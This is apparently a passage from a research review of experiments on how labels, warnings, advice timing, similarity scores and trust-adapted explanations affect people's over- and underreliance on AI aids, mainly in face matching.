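The simplest method is to tell people how accurate the aid is. In the first experiment of their January 2026 paper, Kokje and colleagues tested whether this changes what people do. Each of 94 students judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks, one without advice. In the other three, the same real algorithm gave advice and was right on about 93% of pairs, but an on-screen label listed its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. The researchers rotated the labels so that every set of faces appeared with each label.

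| Label | Odds of a correct answer, relative to no advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.34 | 1.16 to 1.55 |
| 70% | 1.19 | 1.04 to 1.37 |
| Unknown | 1.36 | 1.18 to 1.58 |

After a correction for multiple comparisons, students did significantly better with advice than without it under the "95%" and "unknown" labels (both p < .001), but the improvement under the "70%" label fell just short of significance (p = .056). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the "95%" and "70%" labels (p = .226).

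The small overall difference combines two opposite changes. Compared with the "95%" label, the "70%" label lowered the odds of a correct answer by 17% when the advice was right and raised them by about 44% when it was wrong. The interaction between the "70%" label and wrong advice was significant (odds ratio 1.74, 95% interval 1.09 to 2.76, p = .019). For a typical student and face pair, the model's coefficients imply that accuracy fell from 95% to 94% with right advice and rose from 73% to 79% with wrong advice. Right advice was almost 13 times as common, so the net effect was a loss of less than half a percentage point.

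Kokje and colleagues write in their discussion that they found no significant interaction, which conflicts with their table. They may have meant the corrected comparisons between labels, which were not significant for right advice (p = .066) or wrong advice (p = .191). Only 14 of the 192 pairs came with wrong advice, so the estimates for those pairs are imprecise.

Kokje and colleagues' experiment provides evidence on whether trust causes the gain that Carragher and colleagues found in an observational comparison. Each student worked under all the labels, so differences between labels cannot come from differences between people. The pattern suggests that believing an aid is more accurate makes people follow it more, whether it is right or wrong, as one would expect if trust raises both switch rates.

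But the experiment does not establish that the extra reliance produces a larger gain. Without advice, 30 of the 94 students already beat the aid's accuracy, so many had little or nothing to gain by following it more. A stronger test would use harder faces. It would also measure trust after people had read the label but before they saw any advice, to check whether the label affected reliance by changing trust.

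Nor did a high stated accuracy help more than no statement at all, in line with Carragher and Hancock's earlier results.

### Warnings and instructions

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested messages that drew attention to an AI's mistakes. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. They saw images of tissue containing dark and light cells and decided which colour was more common. For the first 60 images, an AI displayed "positive" or "negative" above each one. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same mixture of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI.

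In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 online participants, replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table gives error rates for the mixture that the AI always got wrong.

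| Experiment and message | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3, general warning but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better than emphasising the rate of success, but their evidence for this is weak. Of the two informed groups, only the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group with no information in the second half of the aided phase (p = .022). However, the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = .997).

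The general warning was effective in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on. It may have helped after the AI was turned off, when unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, but warned participants did not. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

On images where the AI was right, nearly everyone answered correctly with or without a message. This is weak evidence that warnings reduce overreliance without doing harm, because people seldom needed the AI's corrections and so could lose little by rejecting more of its advice. In the third experiment, people without the AI were right on about 97% of the first 60 images, while the AI was right on 83%. Having its help lowered people's accuracy to about 94%.

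People can know roughly how often an AI errs without knowing which of its answers are wrong. In the first experiment, the group given no accuracy information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate. Yet this group followed the AI's wrong advice most often.

These experiments also provide limited evidence about cases where an aid is worse than its users, in which the gain formula predicts that trust will do harm. In all three, people who made more errors on the misleading images reported more trust in healthcare AI (correlations of .35 to .42). But participants answered the trust question afterwards, and it was not about this particular AI.

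### An instruction to stay sceptical

Vicente and Matute's aid was so poor that users lost little by being cautious. Peters and Scharlau (2025) used an aid that was usually much better than its users in *Interacting with fallible AI*. Their 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to learn or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They did the task alone in one session and with simulated AI advice in another. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, dropped in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

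Before the second session, half the participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors, and that they should use it. The others also read that some errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was useful for judging the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

The sceptical instruction did not help. Participants' ability to tell the two kinds of image apart (d′) improved by 0.85 with the instruction and 0.89 without it. Correct advice helped people with the instruction by 0.13 less than it helped those without it, a small difference whose 95% interval excluded zero. Wrong advice hurt them by 0.07 less, but that interval included zero. Peters and Scharlau write in the abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but in the discussion they describe no overall change and a slight tendency towards worse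 results, which fits the figures better. Only one of the study's four parts suggested a benefit.

Switch rates were almost identical in the two groups. When their earlier answer had differed from the AI's, participants switched to the AI's answer on about 74% of the images where it was right and about 35% where it was wrong. Two of the paper's tables swap these percentages, but the swapped figures are inconsistent with the totals for accepted advice. Some of these changes would have happened without advice, because people do not always give the same answer to the same image on different days.

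Peters and Scharlau's paper is inconsistent about how trust changed when the advice got worse. They write in the abstract that trust rose and distrust fell, but in the results, discussion and conclusion they report the opposite, which is what they had predicted. Yet the signs of their regression coefficients, read in the usual way, agree with the abstract. Until they clear this up, the experiment is poor evidence for a change in either direction.

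The correlations across people are more informative. Participants who reported more trust switched to the AI's answer more often (r = .43), improved more when it was right (.38), and got worse when it was wrong (−.39). These results are consistent with trust making people switch more often both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. However, participants rated their trust while using the AI, so their experience with it could have influenced both their ratings and their switching.

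People may forget an instruction given at the start. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout reduced overreliance.

### Changing when the advice appears

People who see advice immediately may never form their own opinion. Asking them to answer first, as Hua and colleagues did to count how often people switched answers, might prevent this. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large 2019 study by Green and Chen in which such a two-step workflow improved the joint performance of people and AI. Other designers show advice only when people request it.

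Kokje and colleagues tested advice on request in the first experiment of their February 2026 paper. Eighty people judged 160 pairs of faces with help from an AI that was 92.5% accurate. The AI's answer was always visible for half the pairs, and for the rest participants could press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time.

Making people request the AI's answer did not detectably change overall accuracy (p = .255). When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to request its answer (odds ratio 0.87, p = .049), because they sometimes went without a correction they needed. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. For a typical person and pair, the coefficients imply a loss of 0.6 points when the AI was right and a gain of 6.5 points when it was wrong. These effects almost cancel because the AI was seldom wrong.

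People agreed with advice they had requested more than with advice that was always visible. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for advice when they were unsure, and so were open to persuasion. On pairs where the AI was wrong, people did best when they had not asked for its advice.

In one condition of the paper's last experiment, people saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their first one. Kokje and colleagues report that overreliance was 0.9% of all pairs in this condition, compared with 2.1% when the advice was always visible. But the lower figure leaves out pairs on which the person and the AI initially made the same mistake, because no advice appeared on them, while the 2.1% includes such shared mistakes. Comparing final answers on all pairs gives a different result.

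| Final answers | Advice always visible | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Correct overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

On this count, people ended up agreeing with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both differences were significant, but the overall improvement was not. On the pairs the AI got wrong, about 26% of people's first answers matched its mistake before they saw any advice, and people gave up right answers after being contradicted on another 12%. The figures for wrong advice come from only three pairs per person in each condition.

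Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, also found more overreliance when people answered before seeing the AI's prediction. They recruited 300 people online and analysed data from 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and used students' grades and background to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw its prediction at once and others only after giving their own. About half of each group also saw an explanation.

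Spillner and colleagues found that answering first raised the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by about 58% (coefficient 0.46, p = .001), although their abstract says only that they found no evidence that it reduces overreliance. Agreement over all 15 students also rose slightly, but the increase was not quite significant (p = .06). Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the effect could be specific to those four students.

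This contradicts some earlier work. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which making people answer first reduced overreliance compared with showing them an explanation immediately. They also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had answered first. Professional confidence might explain the radiologists' behaviour. Spillner and colleagues suggest that their own participants became more open to advice after spending time on a first answer.

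Participants' stated trust was only weakly related to what they did. Its correlation was .25 both with how often they agreed with the AI and with how often they switched when it contradicted them. This is higher than the average of .15 in Patton's review, but differences in trust still account for only about 6% of the differences in reliance. People who felt they knew more about the subject reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it detectably more.

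*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that broke a complex task into visible steps and found no significant difference in trust. How much the workflow helped people depended on whether they made the right decisions at the intermediate steps.

### Similarity scores

Unlike the methods described so far, a similarity score gives people new evidence about the case in front of them, at least in principle. If an algorithm answers "same" whenever two faces score above 60%, an answer based on a score of 61% deserves less trust than one based on 95%.

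In the third experiment of their January paper, Kokje and colleagues added such scores to the AI's answers for half of 160 face pairs. The 75 participants were about one percentage point more accurate with the scores. They improved only when the AI was right, where their odds of a correct answer rose by 36%. When the AI was wrong, the scores appeared to make them slightly less accurate, but this difference was not significant (p = .102).

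When the AI was wrong, its scores mostly lay close to the threshold, so participants could have learned to look harder at those pairs. They seem not to have done this, and the scores made them more certain of their answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Kokje and colleagues think the extra information simply increased people's trust in the system.

In the February paper, Kokje and colleagues explained the threshold to 77 people and let them request the scores for half the pairs. This did not improve overall accuracy either. Participants asked for a score on 20% of the pairs where the AI was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. But after asking, they followed the AI's advice less, even when it was right. They appear to have requested scores when they already doubted the AI, and the scores did not resolve their doubts.

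Earlier studies also found no overall benefit from similarity scores. Mueller and colleagues found that people's answers were less biased when they saw only a score than when they saw only the AI's verdict. Seeing a score alone may make people look at the faces, whereas adding one to a verdict seems to make the verdict more convincing.

### Confidence and explanations

AI systems can also display how confident they are in an answer or explain how they reached it. Spillner and colleagues cite some studies in which this information improved the fit between trust and reliability, some in which it increased overreliance, and some in which it had no effect. A meta-analysis cited by Vicente and Matute found that explanations made no significant difference to the joint performance of people and AI. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment on artificially generated faces in which people did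 better with an AI's verdict but not with maps of the regions that had influenced it.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) took a more promising approach by estimating how likely the person and the AI each were to be right about each case. One version displayed both estimates, and others used them to adapt the workflow or the AI's recommendation. These methods reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance, and joint performance improved. They directly address which side is more likely to be right when the person and the AI disagree, but they require enough information about each person to predict their mistakes.

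Work from 2026 provides little evidence that showing everyone an explanation every time brings trust into line with reliability. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the explanation highlighted the three facts about a student that best supported the AI's prediction. It had no significant effect on agreement with the AI, including when the AI was wrong. Its relation to trust depended on the workflow. Among people who answered first, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with an explanation and 3.20 without one. Among those who did not answer first, it was 3.09 with an explanation and 3.25 without one. An explanation that raises trust in one version of a system may therefore not do so in another.

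An explanation that only supports the AI's answer gives people reasons to accept that answer whether it is right or wrong. To help people tell the difference, the explanation would have to be less convincing when the AI is wrong, or come with arguments against the answer.

### Adapting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used both kinds of explanation and chose which to show based on how much each person trusted the AI at that moment. In one task, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options each. In the other, doctors recruited online diagnosed invented patients from their symptoms, choosing among four conditions. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI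 from 0 to 10.

The first version of the simulated AI was right as often as its stated confidence implied, and averaged 71% correct. The second was overconfident and averaged 64%. Without help, participants got 67% of the science questions right, and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right. Each condition had 30 people on the science task and 20 doctors on the diagnosis task, which used only the first version of the AI.

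Srinivasan and Thomason first examined how trust related to reliance without any intervention. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers also report correlations of .80 to .95 between trust and the switch rate, far above those in other studies. They calculated these from the average switch rate at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual answers. The figures therefore cannot be compared with Spillner and colleagues' .25, which is a correlation across people.

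In the first intervention, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer whenever trust was 4 or lower. At those moments, underreliance fell by 13% to 31% depending on the task and AI, and accuracy on disagreements improved by 10% to 19%. Giving supporting explanations on every problem was less useful and made the doctors less accurate.

In the second intervention, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy improved by 8% to 20%. Srinivasan and Thomason do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. In a further experiment that used both interventions, the benefits added up.

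The researchers also tested the combination with a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (2024), on the science questions, with 30 people in each group. The table covers disagreements when trust was low or high.

| Measure | No intervention | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
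| Sum of the two error rates, at low and high trust together | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final answers correct, at low and high trust together | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The third row matters most for discrimination. It would be 100% if people switched at random, and the amount by which it falls below 100% is the difference between the two switch rates. That difference rose from about 17 points to 32, so people had become better at choosing when to switch.

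Some of this benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants shown a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, while those without an intervention did not. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause without any explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message before the AI's answer saying it was "thinking" had little effect.

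The comparisons are also only partly randomized. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to conditions at random, but their main analysis covers only moments of low or high trust. An explanation can affect a person's later trust, and so change which of their answers are analyzed. When they included all disagreements, the benefits were smaller but mostly remained.

Outside an experiment, the AI would not usually have a measure of its user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers. Estimates from their best method had a correlation of .51 with people's trust ratings, and none of their methods was good at detecting moments of low or high trust.

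High trust is also not always excessive. An officer who rates a 95% accurate system at 9 out of 10 may trust it about the right amount. Arguing against its answers whenever this officer's trust was high would mean arguing against 19 right answers for every wrong one. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing trust with the system's actual ability instead of using a fixed threshold.

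### More reliance, less reliance or better judgement

| Method | When the advice was right | When it was wrong | What appears to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the aid "70%" instead of "95%" | Slightly less accurate | More accurate, but uncertain | Less reliance |
| General warning about errors | No clear change | Fewer errors in one experiment, not in its repeat | Unclear, because people hardly needed the aid |
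| Instruction to stay sceptical | Slightly smaller improvement | No clear change | Slightly less reliance, if anything |
| Advice on request | Slightly less accurate | More accurate, but uncertain | Less reliance |
| Advice only after disagreement | More accurate | Less accurate | More agreement with the AI |
| Similarity score beside the answer | More accurate | Less accurate, but uncertain | More reliance |
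| Explanations adapted to trust | Fewer corrections rejected at low trust | Fewer errors accepted at high trust | Better discrimination |

Labels and advice on request come closest to being worthwhile. In those two experiments, the AI was right 12 to 13 times as often as it was wrong, so each point of accuracy lost on right advice needed a gain of 12 to 13 points on wrong advice to offset it. The estimated gains for each point lost were about 7 points for the "70%" label and 10 for advice on request. On these estimates, neither method would have been worthwhile unless wrongly accepting an impostor is considered worse than delaying a genuine traveller.

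Explanations adapted to trust are the only recent method here with good evidence that they help people tell good advice from bad. In at least one setting with a simulated AI, counter-explanations reduced the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates by a larger percentage than they reduced overreliance alone. People must therefore have also rejected good advice less often, which greater wariness alone would not explain. But the evidence comes from small groups using AIs about as accurate as the participants, with feedback after every answer. Face matching usually involves a much better aid and no feedback.

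Because a facial recognition system's mistakes tend to lie near the threshold, Kokje and colleagues suggest leaving only the uncertain pairs to people and letting the system decide the rest. An officer would then no longer have to work out which of the system's confident answers to doubt. But the officer would have to judge the uncertain pairs without advice, and people often struggle with the same pairs as algorithms.
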